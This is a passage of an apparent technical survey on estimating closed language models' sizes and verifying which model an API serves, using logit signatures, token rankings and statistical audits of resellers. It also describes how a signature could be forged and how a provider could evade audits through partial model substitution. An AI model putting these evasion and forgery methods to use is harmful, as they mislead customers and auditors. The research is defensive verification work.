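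The interval is probably too narrow for closed models in general. Li left some open-weight models out of the fit because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their recall. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model has the same problem, and so can't exclude it.

An estimate from the line is the size of a typical open-weight model with the same score. Li describes the estimates for models that refuse many questions as lower bounds, since these models may know more than they reveal. But the line overestimates the size of DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its estimates aren't true lower bounds, and a closed model with better training data could also be smaller than its estimate.

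### How well a model remembers famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) tested recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every developer's training data includes *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so how well a model recalls them should depend less on its data and more on its size.

The test uses 37 such texts. For each, Nikolić takes random passages of 4 to 24 words and asks the model for the next word, using five versions of the instructions. The model gets credit if any of its five answers is right. Four obscure texts provide a baseline for how well it predicts words it hasn't memorised. Testing one model takes 123,000 requests, most of them very short.

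This produces 444 accuracy measurements per model. Nikolić combines them into one score, z, using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Fitting a curve to 19 dense open-weight models gives

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

where N is again in billions. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. Half the estimate therefore serves as one lower bound.

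A second lower bound comes from comparing the closed model with each dense model. A statistical test checks whether the closed model's overall lead across the texts is too large to be due to chance. The bound is the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats. In comparisons among dense models, about 90 percent of such findings were correct. Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds, so one wrong finding can make the result too high.

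These bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the test, according to the sizes Nikolić lists, but one of those sizes looks wrong. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion, but that model is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. The experts share some weights, so multiplying counts them more than once. The lower bound for WizardLM-2 was 151 billion, which is slightly above its actual size.

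Most of the other bounds were far too low to serve as estimates. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has about a trillion parameters, but its bound was only 111 billion.

Among closed models, the bounds were 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. The identical bounds are weak evidence for this, because they mean only that all three models beat Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A and no larger dense model. MiMo-V2-Pro, which has nine times as many parameters as Command A, got the same bound.

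The method avoids some refusals by asking for only one word, but it requires the user to switch off the model's reasoning, so it can't be used on GPT-6.2 Astra, which always reasons before it answers. Nikolić did not test GPT-5.5.

### Estimating size from price and speed

Before these tests, analysts usually estimated a model's size from its price and how fast it generates text. To generate a token, the provider's chips have to read the model's active weights from memory. Suppose the chips can read 20 terabytes a second and the model generates 100 tokens a second. The chips can then read at most 200 gigabytes per token, so the model has at most 200 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 100 billion if each takes up two.

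This approach measures how fast a model generates text, while NightVision measures how fast it processes input. Unknown hardware and other customers' requests affect both measurements. The precision of the weights is also unknown, and speculative decoding makes a model look smaller. Prices include an unknown profit margin. Li estimates that sizes inferred from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

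The research group Epoch AI used the price and speed of leading models to argue that they had shrunk. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, and estimates that the leading models of December 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that Epoch estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

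### Do the estimates agree?

The table below gives the estimates for closed models that at least two sources cover. Where Li doesn't give an estimate, the figure comes from applying the line to the model's score.

| Model | Obscure facts (90% interval) | Famous texts (lower bound) | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 245 billion (77–785 billion) | 9 billion | About 7 billion active, from width |
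| GPT-4o | 390 billion (120 billion–1.2 trillion) | 111 billion | About 200 billion, from price and speed |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion (0.4–4.0 trillion) | 433 billion | – |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion (0.6–6.6 trillion) | – | 3 trillion, from xAI's chief executive |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3 trillion) | – | 3 trillion, from xAI's chief executive |

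GPT-4o is the only model here whose size has been estimated in three ways: from obscure facts, from famous texts, and from price and speed. All three estimates are compatible with about 200 billion parameters, but also with twice that.

The results for GPT-4.1 are much harder to reconcile. Nikolić estimated 122 billion parameters from famous texts, before halving that figure to get a lower bound. The estimate from obscure facts is about 18 times as large as the 122 billion. For the open mixture-of-experts models, the true size was never much more than five times the estimate from famous texts. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses a question, so lucky guesses may have raised its score on obscure facts.

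The estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo also conflict. If the API still served the version whose width Finlayson and colleagues measured, the model would need 11 times as many total parameters as active ones, even at the low end of the interval estimated from obscure facts. Mixtral 8x7B, from the same period, has fewer than four times as many. The estimate from obscure facts is probably too high, though the inference from width was also uncertain.

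Even when the two memory tests agree, they may both be wrong. For Llama 4 Scout, the estimate from obscure facts was 35 billion parameters and the estimate from famous texts was 37 billion, but the model has 109 billion. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 300B, the estimates were 73 and 89 billion. Both tests depend on what a model remembers from training, so unusual training can skew both estimates in the same way.

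xAI provides the best available check on a closed model. In November 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* also reports the planned size of Grok 5. Li's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about a third lower than Musk's figure, which is well within both intervals. This supports the method, but not strongly, because any figure from about 0.6 to 6 trillion would have been within both intervals. Musk's figure is also a spoken remark without technical documentation.

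OpenAI has not confirmed the size of GPT-4 or any of its models in the table. The widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is about three times the line's estimate for GPT-4's score, and is near the upper end of the interval.

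## Can one output vector identify the model that produced it?

Many models have the same width or parameter count, so neither number is enough to identify a model. But if an output includes a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, a single position in the text can be enough, because a model's output layer restricts which sets of logprobs it can produce. Researchers call such a restriction a signature and have described three: the subspace that contains a model's logits, an ellipse within that subspace, and the set of orders in which the model can rank its tokens. The subspace is easy to forge, but the other two are much harder.

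### Testing an output against a model's image

A model's logits lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the model's width, d. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues called this subspace the model's image. In the toy model from earlier, the logits always have the form (a, b, a + b, a − b).

Suppose someone claims that the toy model produced the logits (2, 1, 3, 4). A tester can check this with least squares, which finds the values of a and b that make the sum of squared differences as small as possible. The best fit is a = 3 and b = 0, which gives (3, 0, 3, 3). The remaining difference has a length of about 1.73, so the claim is false. For the genuine output (2, 1, 3, 1), the fit is exact. For a real model, the tester finds the vector x that brings Wx closest to the output s and calculates the distance

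‖s − Wx‖

Rounding moves even genuine outputs a small distance from the subspace, so the tester has to set a threshold. A tester who doesn't have W can use d linearly independent outputs from the model's API instead, because they span the same subspace.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model whose developers published many checkpoints, or versions saved during training. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's image, but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it. The test doesn't require the prompt, so a company that resells an open-weight model in breach of its licence can't hide the model's identity by adding secret instructions to each prompt.

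In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) applied the same test to Google's Gemma and to copies of it that they had altered with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

| Model that produced the outputs | Average distance from Gemma's image |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00008 |
| Gemma, attention layers fine-tuned | 0.00007 to 0.00011 |
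| Gemma, output matrix fine-tuned | 670,000 to 760,000 |
| A newer version of Gemma | 550,000 |

The large values are probably squared distances. Over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a squared distance of 550,000 means a typical error of about 1.5 logits per token, while an unsquared distance of that size would mean an error of more than 1,000.

Fine-tuning therefore destroys this signature only if it changes the output matrix. A thief can easily change that matrix, so a mismatch doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. The size of the mismatch doesn't show how closely they are related either, since the fine-tuned copies were further from the original than the newer version was.

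Yang and Wu also counted how many new directions 300 outputs from each model added to Gemma's image. Outputs from copies whose output matrix was fine-tuned with LoRA added only 11 to 22, because LoRA can add no more directions than the rank of its update. Outputs from the newer version added 300. This count can reveal a copy made with LoRA, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W, so it could add far more directions.

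Anyone who knows the image can forge an output that passes the test. In the toy model, a forger can choose a = 5 and b = 2 and present (5, 2, 7, 3). With a real model, the forger can choose about d of the logits freely and calculate the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 under the API rules of early 2024. So a matching output came either from the model or from someone who had collected its image.

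### How normalisation creates an ellipse

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. It relies on the normalisation step just before W, which the toy model has so far left out.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the hidden vector (2, 1), that average is 2.5 and its square root is about 1.58, so the result is (1.26, 0.63). The vector (3, −1) becomes (1.34, −0.45). Every normalised vector in this model, including these two, has length √2, so they all lie on a circle. In a model of width d, they lie on a sphere of radius √d.

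W then stretches this circle. In the toy model, the logits of tokens A and B are the two entries of the normalised vector, so a² + b² = 2. The logit of token C is c = a + b. Replacing b with c − a gives

2a² − 2ac + c² = 2

which is a tilted ellipse on a graph of A's logit against C's. In more dimensions, the result is strictly an ellipsoid. Most models also multiply each normalised entry by a learned number, and some add an offset, which changes the shape and position of the ellipse. In models that use LayerNorm, the ellipse has one dimension fewer.

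The forged output (5, 2, 7, 3) lies in the toy model's image, but 5² + 2² is 29 instead of 2, so it fails the new test. For a real model, the tester works backwards from the logprobs to the normalised vector and checks its length. The tester needs W and the learned numbers and offset, but not the prompt or the rest of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the images of the other models, using the tokens that all the vocabularies shared, so that every output would have passed the image test for every model. The outputs were still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced them. The test also separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

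### The cost of forging an ellipse

The only known way to forge a new point on a secret ellipse is to work out the whole ellipse from genuine outputs. In two dimensions, the equation of an ellipse can take the form

Q₁a² + Q₂ab + Q₃b² + P₁a + P₂b = 1

It has five unknown coefficients. Each genuine output supplies values for a and b, and so gives one linear equation in those coefficients. Five outputs are enough to solve for them, provided the equations are independent. With width d, there are d(d + 1)/2 squares and products and d single terms, so the number of outputs required is

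d(d + 3)/2

or about d²/2. A width of 4,096 requires 8.4 million outputs, while the image requires only 4,096. With fewer outputs, many different ellipses fit the data, and the forger can't tell which is the right one.

The forger also needs the logprobs of about d tokens for each output, and an API returns only a few per request. The number of requests therefore grows with d³, and the prompts have to get longer to remain distinct. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

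| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

If gpt-3.5-turbo's width is 4,096, the cost falls to about $103,000. But the estimates assume customers can use logit bias to find the logprob of any token. OpenAI blocked the cheapest way of doing this in March 2024, so the true costs would probably be higher.

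Next, the forger has to solve the equations. Standard methods for solving n equations in n unknowns take time proportional to n³. Since n is about d²/2, the time grows with d⁶, so doubling the width d makes the calculation 64 times longer. Finlayson and colleagues timed an ellipse-fitting program in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. From those times, they extrapolated that fitting the ellipse of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they meant this only as a rough guide.

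A forger with a supercomputer might need far less time. Solving 33.6 million linear equations directly takes about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could in principle finish in about seven hours, if it had around 9 petabytes of memory and rounding errors didn't spoil the fit. The ellipse is therefore better protection against an individual than against a government or a large company. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee, and that someone may find a way to forge points without recovering the ellipse.

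Recovering the ellipse already works at small scale. For a million-parameter model with a width of 64, the recovered ellipse had dimensions and orientation close to the true ones. The estimate of how far W stretches the sphere was slightly low, because real models add a small constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, and this leaves the outputs just inside the ellipse.

### Using the ellipse to settle a dispute

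In cryptography, a message authentication code lets two people who share a secret key check that a message is genuine. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which the ellipse is the key, the logprobs are the message, and their position on the ellipse replaces the tag.

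They imagine a law that requires providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the provider denies producing it, the third party can check the user's saved logprobs against the ellipse. The provider wouldn't have to disclose the rest of the model. But the third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who has the ellipse can calculate new points on it.

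Genuine logprobs can also be misleading, because the test checks each position separately. An attacker could collect many real outputs and splice them together so that their most likely tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote, and every position would pass. The provider could prevent this by giving the third party a record of everything the model has ever produced, but that might cost too much. Alternatively, since researchers have trained models to reconstruct the preceding text from logprobs, the third party could check whether each set of logprobs fits the words that supposedly came before it.

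An attacker could also ask the model to repeat a harmful sentence and then leave that request out of the evidence. The ellipse test would correctly show that the model produced the sentence, but not that the attacker had asked it to.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a standard authentication code would be more secure, but note that the provider would have to build it into the API, whereas nearly every language model already has an ellipse. Their legal scheme would still require the provider to disclose the ellipse and return enough logprobs, and a provider willing to do that could probably add a standard code as well.

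Some APIs return only 20 logprobs, which a tester can use to rule a model out but not to confirm a match. With fewer than d logprobs, genuine outputs fall inside a flattened version of the ellipse, and many outputs from other models may fall there too. A constant temperature setting causes less trouble because it scales the ellipse by the same factor for every output.

### Token rankings

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) describe a signature that requires only a ranking of the tokens from most to least likely. A ranking is feasible for a model if some hidden vector h puts the logits Wh in that order.

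In the toy model, A's logit is always halfway between those of C and D, so A can't rank first or last unless there is a tie. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings are feasible. The share is far smaller in larger models. With 32,000 tokens and a width of 400, about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ rankings are feasible. A ranking from one model is therefore extremely unlikely to be feasible for another by chance. A program can test a ranking by searching for an h that satisfies every inequality the ranking implies, such as "A's logit exceeds B's".

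Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.00012, none of the full rankings was feasible. They conclude that any change to a model's weights changes the signature completely. But by their definition, feasibility depends only on W, so fine-tuning that leaves W unchanged would not affect it.

Partial rankings can work too, if they are long enough. For one ranking from Olmo 3, the first 2,481 tokens were enough to rule out the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Finding that number took about 30 minutes of computing. OpenAI's API lists at most 20 tokens, far too few to separate models this similar. Customers can build a longer ranking if an API lets them ban tokens, by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and then banning it, but this takes one request per token.

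### In what sense are rankings unforgeable?

Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding an output matrix that allows a given set of token rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known efficient solution. The proof uses matrices of width 2, so each token's row is a point on a plane. A hidden vector sets a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns through 180 degrees, neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places one pair at a time until the order has reversed.

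Some sequences of rankings follow this pattern, but no set of points can produce them. The smallest example has five tokens. Mathematicians had already proved that distinguishing possible sequences from impossible ones is at least as hard as any problem in NP. An efficient method of finding W from rankings would solve that problem too.

The proof covers only the worst case, so rankings from trained language models could be easier to fit. A small experiment suggests that fitting is also hard in practice. Finlayson and colleagues generated rankings from a random matrix with 128 tokens and a width of 64, then trained a second matrix to reproduce them. Training usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but none of the three resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 new rankings from the original.

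In the work on ellipses, "forgery" meant producing a new output that passes the test, but for rankings it means finding a new output matrix that allows the same rankings as the original. A forger with such a matrix could produce false rankings, but there may be an easier way. Finlayson and colleagues say the question of forging individual outputs remains open for both signatures.

The proof is therefore more useful for checking leaked weights than for settling a dispute over one output. Suppose someone publishes what they say are the weights of a closed model. If long rankings from the model's API are feasible for the published W, the leaker almost certainly had access to the real W. But a user who presents a single ranking as evidence against a provider might have forged it without ever finding W.

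Rankings also leak information about the model. Finlayson and colleagues put Pythia 70M's full rankings in a table and calculated the table's singular values. These dropped sharply after the 512th, revealing the model's width. They also recovered an approximation of the output matrix W, up to the same kind of ambiguity as with logits, but it was much too rough to reproduce the signature. They suggest that a provider return only the top d tokens, which would make the signature available and protect W but disclose the width.

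### What a match leaves unknown

All three tests depend only on the model's final normalisation and output matrix. Two models that share these have the same three signatures, even if their earlier layers differ and they give different answers. A provider could fine-tune the earlier layers to change the model's behaviour, and all three tests would still pass.

Even identical outputs would not show that two models work the same way. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, demonstrates this with a toy model with a single feed-forward block before the output layer. Adding two neurons whose effects cancelled each other left every output unchanged, so the outputs couldn't reveal how many neurons the block had. The inputs also used only 8 of the model's 64 internal dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 independent ways of changing the block's first weight matrix had no effect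 on any output. A large language model receives much more varied inputs, so the proportion could be very different, and Khilar leaves open how far the result extends to realistic architectures.

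## Can the text alone show which model is answering?

Signatures require logprobs or long token rankings, but the APIs for the leading models return only text. An outsider can still use the text to identify which of many known models wrote it. They can also try to verify that an endpoint, meaning one provider's served copy of a model, serves exactly the model it names. Identification works well if the model is among the candidates. Verification catches a complete swap for a few cents, but often misses small changes to the weights and sometimes flags honest providers.

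### Why a model's own name for itself is unreliable

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open-weight models that gave wrong answers. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. These models' training data probably included text from other chatbots.

A provider can also use the system prompt, instructions placed before the user's message, to control what a model says when asked what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without such instructions, the models could identify only their family name and developer, and fewer than 5 percent of their answers about parameter count or numerical precision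 were right.

### How LLMmap identifies a model

LLMmap uses a trained classifier to compare a model's answers to eight questions with the answers of 42 known model versions. It identified the right version more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. It also distinguished two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they accept. Pasquini and colleagues designed it for security testers, because an attacker who knows which model an application uses can prepare an attack using another copy of that model.

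A good question for identifying a model gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt or temperature. One example is asking when the model's training data ends. The answer may be invented, but the classifier can still use it because invented answers tend to differ between versions. Some questions that are weak on their own are useful in combination because they distinguish particular models that the other questions don't.

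The classifier always chooses one of the 42 versions, so it misidentifies any model that isn't on the list. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version of LLMmap that turns each set of answers into a vector, so that sets from the same model have similar vectors. A user can add a new model by storing its vector. If an unknown model's vector is far from every stored one, the model may be missing from the list, but it could also be a listed model with unusual settings.

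### Comparing two sets of answers

To verify an endpoint, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model its provider claims to serve, such as weights downloaded from the developer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to the endpoint and the copy, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. They compare whole sets because random sampling makes individual answers differ even between identical models.

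The researchers define the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is then

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the API answers with "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two answers in each set share two tokens, while answers from different sets share half a token on average. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets would tend to be as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance would be close to zero.

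This is a version of a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly draw two sets from the trusted copy and calculate the distance between them, or repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two original sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5 percent of these distances are as large as the observed one, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

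Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it flags an endpoint that really differs. They used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The median power was 77.4 percent against quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory, and models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test always detected a swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent.

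In summer 2024, a study tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. It accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as genuine, and flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both versions.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
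| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The test flagged 11 endpoints in all, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On one set of prompts, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed as much from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama at a lower temperature, which would explain why its answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights.

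Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed that it quantized models, so passing doesn't prove that an endpoint uses the original weights. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but the paper states that the company did not see the work before publication.

### A test that needs one answer per prompt

A provider might notice a customer repeating each prompt ten times and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending many ordinary prompts once each.

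For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from a local copy of the claimed model. The auditor then uses the local copy to score every answer, including the API's, by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens each token ranks. An answer that always uses the most likely token gets the lowest score. The auditor records the share of local answers that scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so over many prompts the shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

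The invented example below uses five prompts, with the shares sorted from lowest to highest.

| Perfectly even | Honest endpoint | Endpoint with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The substitute's shares are high because it often chooses tokens that the claimed model considers unlikely. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven n sorted shares r₁ to rₙ are:

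ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The result is 0.02 for the honest endpoint and 0.57 for the substitute. With five prompts, an honest endpoint would exceed about 0.44 only one time in twenty, so the test flags the substitute.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and compared their test with the equality test at the same number of API requests. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized model from 0 to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over those shares. A test that couldn't tell the models apart would score about 0.05, because it would still flag 5 percent of endpoints by chance.

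| Substitute | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests could often detect 4-bit models but were almost useless against 8-bit ones. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90.

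### Small changes and mixed answers

Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods on 8-bit models, and all performed poorly. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from its quantized version's text, using 10,000 examples of each. Accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, about the same as chance, whereas the same kind of classifier had reached about 98 percent in earlier work on text from different models.

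Benchmark scores were no better at showing which model was answering. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent. A provider could blame such a small gap on a different temperature setting, or recognise the benchmark's questions and send them to the genuine model.

It is unclear how well the equality test detects 8-bit models. Gao and colleagues found that it detected them well, but Cai and colleagues found that its power was below 20 percent on smaller models in a similar setup. Zhu and colleagues also got poor results, though with fewer answers and a lower temperature.

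A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute answers a share ρ of requests, the provider's distribution moves only that fraction of the way towards the substitute's. The equality test's distance is a squared quantity, so it is multiplied by ρ². With 10 percent of answers substituted, the distance is a hundredth of its value for a complete swap, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when 20 percent of the answers came from the quantized model.

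They conclude that no text-only test reliably catches a determined provider, and recommend hardware that can prove which program and weights it is running. In their trial on an Nvidia chip, using this protection reduced total output by less than 3 percent under heavy load. The provider has to agree to use such hardware.

### Looking for individual answers that don't fit

When a provider uses a different model for only a few answers, averages barely change, but those answers may stand out individually. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for such answers in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. They calculate each token's surprisal, which is minus its logprob under the claimed model. For each answer, they subtract the expected total surprisal from the actual total, then divide by the total's standard deviation. The result, z, is near zero for a typical answer.

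As a simplified example, suppose the claimed model always chooses between a likely token, with probability 0.9, and an unlikely one, with probability 0.1. An answer of 30 tokens contains three unlikely ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64. If an answer contains eight, z is (8 − 3)/1.64, or about 3.04. Fewer than 1 percent of 30-token answers from the claimed model would contain eight or more. API-TAIL counts any answer with a z above 3 as atypical.

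A higher temperature can also produce unlikely tokens. At a temperature of about 1.6, the unlikely token's probability rises to 0.2, and about a quarter of honest answers contain eight or more unlikely tokens. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the z values of all the answers add up to roughly zero, then counts the atypical answers. At the new temperature, an answer would need 13 unlikely tokens to count as atypical.

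Other legitimate settings can also produce a few atypical answers. Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations they considered legitimate, with different temperatures, system prompts, penalties for repeating words, and levels of numerical precision. They set the threshold at between five and eight atypical answers out of 200, high enough to keep false alarms to about 5 percent under each configuration.

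They then tested 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. When 10 percent of answers were substituted, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, API-TAIL detected it at most 7 percent of the time, even with 25 percent of answers substituted. The method also isn't designed to detect quantization, because the legitimate configurations include quantized weights.

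Mei and colleagues report that the rank test and the equality test had no power to detect 10 percent substitution on short answers once their thresholds allowed for the same configurations. That comparison depends partly on what an audit is for. Zhu and colleagues want their test to detect a changed temperature, since a customer who set one may want to know if the provider ignored it. API-TAIL is designed not to flag such changes.

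### Testing closed models

The rank test and API-TAIL need the claimed model's weights, so they don't work on closed models. An auditor can instead compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five questions that have only a few possible answers, such as a choice from a list of numbers, letters or colours. Models asked to choose at random return some options more often than others, and these options differ between models.

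Suppose the official API chose the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, and a reseller's API chose it in 20 of 50. At the official rate, the reseller's API would have chosen it about 35 times. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a probability of less than one in 100,000 that so large a difference would arise by chance. Miao and colleagues combine the results for the five questions so that one very informative question can outweigh several uninformative ones.

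The test covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with 50 answers to each question. For the four models studied most closely, it distinguished honest service from a complete swap more than 99.5 percent of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the official answers.

After detecting a difference, the auditor can look for the known model that best explains the answers. In simulations, ten answers to each question were almost always enough to identify the substitute, and the method could also estimate what share of requests the substitute had answered. But the substitute was always among the known models the auditor considered, and the simulated reseller didn't try to recognise the test questions.

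### How honest service can look like fraud

All these tests compare text, which depends on more than the weights. Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models locally and through several APIs with randomness switched off, so the answers should have been identical. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how graphics processors round numbers.

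Some differences that have nothing to do with the weights set off alarms often:

| What differed | Test and model | How often the test raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space at the start of answers | Equality test, Mistral 7B | 100%, or 21% after correction |
| System prompt added by the provider | API-TAIL, Qwen3.8-27B | 79% on short answers, 99% on long ones |
| Penalty settings missing from the legitimate configurations | API-TAIL, Qwen3.8-27B from its own developer | 27% |
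| Request for direct, lowercase or JSON answers | Test by Miao and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash | 99–100% |

Treating more settings as legitimate reduces false alarms but can hide real substitutions. The auditor also has to decide which changes a customer should accept. A short system prompt that asks for polite answers may be harmless, while one that disables safety rules isn't, even if the weights are the same.

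The official API may not be a fixed reference either. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that one model name can cover different weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings and hardware. They collected 69,600 observations of OpenAI's system fingerprint over two months. None of the six model names they studied, including those that referred to a dated version, had a fingerprint stable enough to identify one configuration. A reseller could therefore fail a test because the official service had changed since the auditor collected the reference answers.

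### An audit of resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited shadow APIs, its term for services that resell access to closed models in places where the developers don't offer it. These services use their own accounts and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers, then tested eight models on each of three popular ones between September and December 2025.

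They used LLMmap with an updated list of models, and the equality test on up to four sets of questions per model.

| Service | LLMmap matched a different model | Right model, but unusually distant | Equality tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 19 of 22 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 22 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 14 of 22 |

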